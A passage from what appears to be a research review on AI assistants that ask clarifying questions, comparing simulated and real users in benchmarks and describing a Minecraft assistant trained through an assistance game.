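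Models can be trained to ask better questions. *HiL-Bench* trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward for finding gaps without asking irrelevant questions. The model then passed more tasks, and training on one of the two kinds of task also improved its results on the other. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write questions about incomplete software tasks, rewarding questions about the kinds of detail that most affected success. The model matched GPT-5 while asking 41 per cent fewer questions, and reached 88 per cent of the score achieved when the tasks included full details.

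### When the user is another program

Most of these results depend on simulated users, and the design of the simulation can bias the estimates in either direction. *Ambig-SWE* used GPT-4o as the user, gave it the full report, and let it tell the model which files to change. Few real users are so well prepared, so the 78 per cent is probably too high. Trinh and colleagues simulated the user with a program that replied "irrelevant question" unless a question matched one of the listed gaps. A helpful colleague would often guess what the model meant, so this rule may make the recovered share too low.

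Tang and colleagues compared simulated and real users. Nineteen people answered questions from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 79 sessions, using notes that contained the missing facts. An ordinary language model then played the same role on the same 22 tasks.

| | Simulated user | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| First plan unworkable, all facts given at the start | 3.0% | 6.3% |
| First plan unworkable, facts available only by asking | 48.5% | 32.9% |
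| Last plan unworkable, facts available only by asking | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Replies to a wrong plan that left out the correcting fact | 7% | 43% |

Hiding the facts raised the failure rate of first plans by 45.5 percentage points with the simulated user but by only 26.6 points with people, so the simulation exaggerated the damage before any feedback. It also made recovery look easier, because the simulated user usually explained what was wrong with a rejected plan, while people often said only that it was wrong.

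To make their main results more realistic, Tang and colleagues built a second simulated user from the recorded sessions. It withheld the correcting fact 48 per cent of the time, and its replies were about as short as people's. The four planning models' scores in the earlier table come from conversations with this simulated user. Even the real participants had an advantage over many principals, because their notes listed exactly which facts the system lacked. A manager who has known for years that a van holds 60 crates may not realise that this fact is missing from the records.

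### An assistant trained to work under uncertainty

The systems discussed so far are general language models that were not trained on an assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a Minecraft assistant by having it play one, and tested it with both simulated and real players.

The assistant trained with a simulated player. To create this player, the researchers recorded 18 building sessions with five people, trained a network to imitate them, and added a search procedure that favoured moves towards the finished house. The simulated player worked at a realistic pace, completing 91 per cent of a house in 20 minutes, compared with 95 per cent for the people. Simulated players that learned only to maximise the score built much faster than people and predicted people's moves badly. Assistants that trained with those players gave the least help to the other simulated players.

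With the realistic simulated player, the assistant built 26 per cent of the house and reduced the player's actions by 27 per cent. To express this reduction as a share of the gap, we need to know how much an assistant that knows the plan would reduce the player's actions. If that assistant would do half the work and so halve the player's actions, the trained assistant achieved about 54 per cent of the possible reduction. If the assistant that knows the plan could do more than half the work, the share would be lower.

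Sixteen people then each built the same house in the game five times. The first time was for practice. They then built it alone, with the trained assistant, with a program trained to imitate a human assistant, and with an expert human, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer actions with the trained assistant than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided test). This is good evidence that the assistant helps real players as well as the simulated one, but the sample is too small to estimate precisely how much it helps.

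Participants rated the human expert as more helpful than the trained assistant, but neither could see the plan. The difference in ratings therefore reflects how well each used the player's behaviour, and does not measure how much more a fully informed assistant would help.

The players could see the finished house as a transparent blueprint inside the game, so they never had to work out what they wanted, unlike people designing their own houses.
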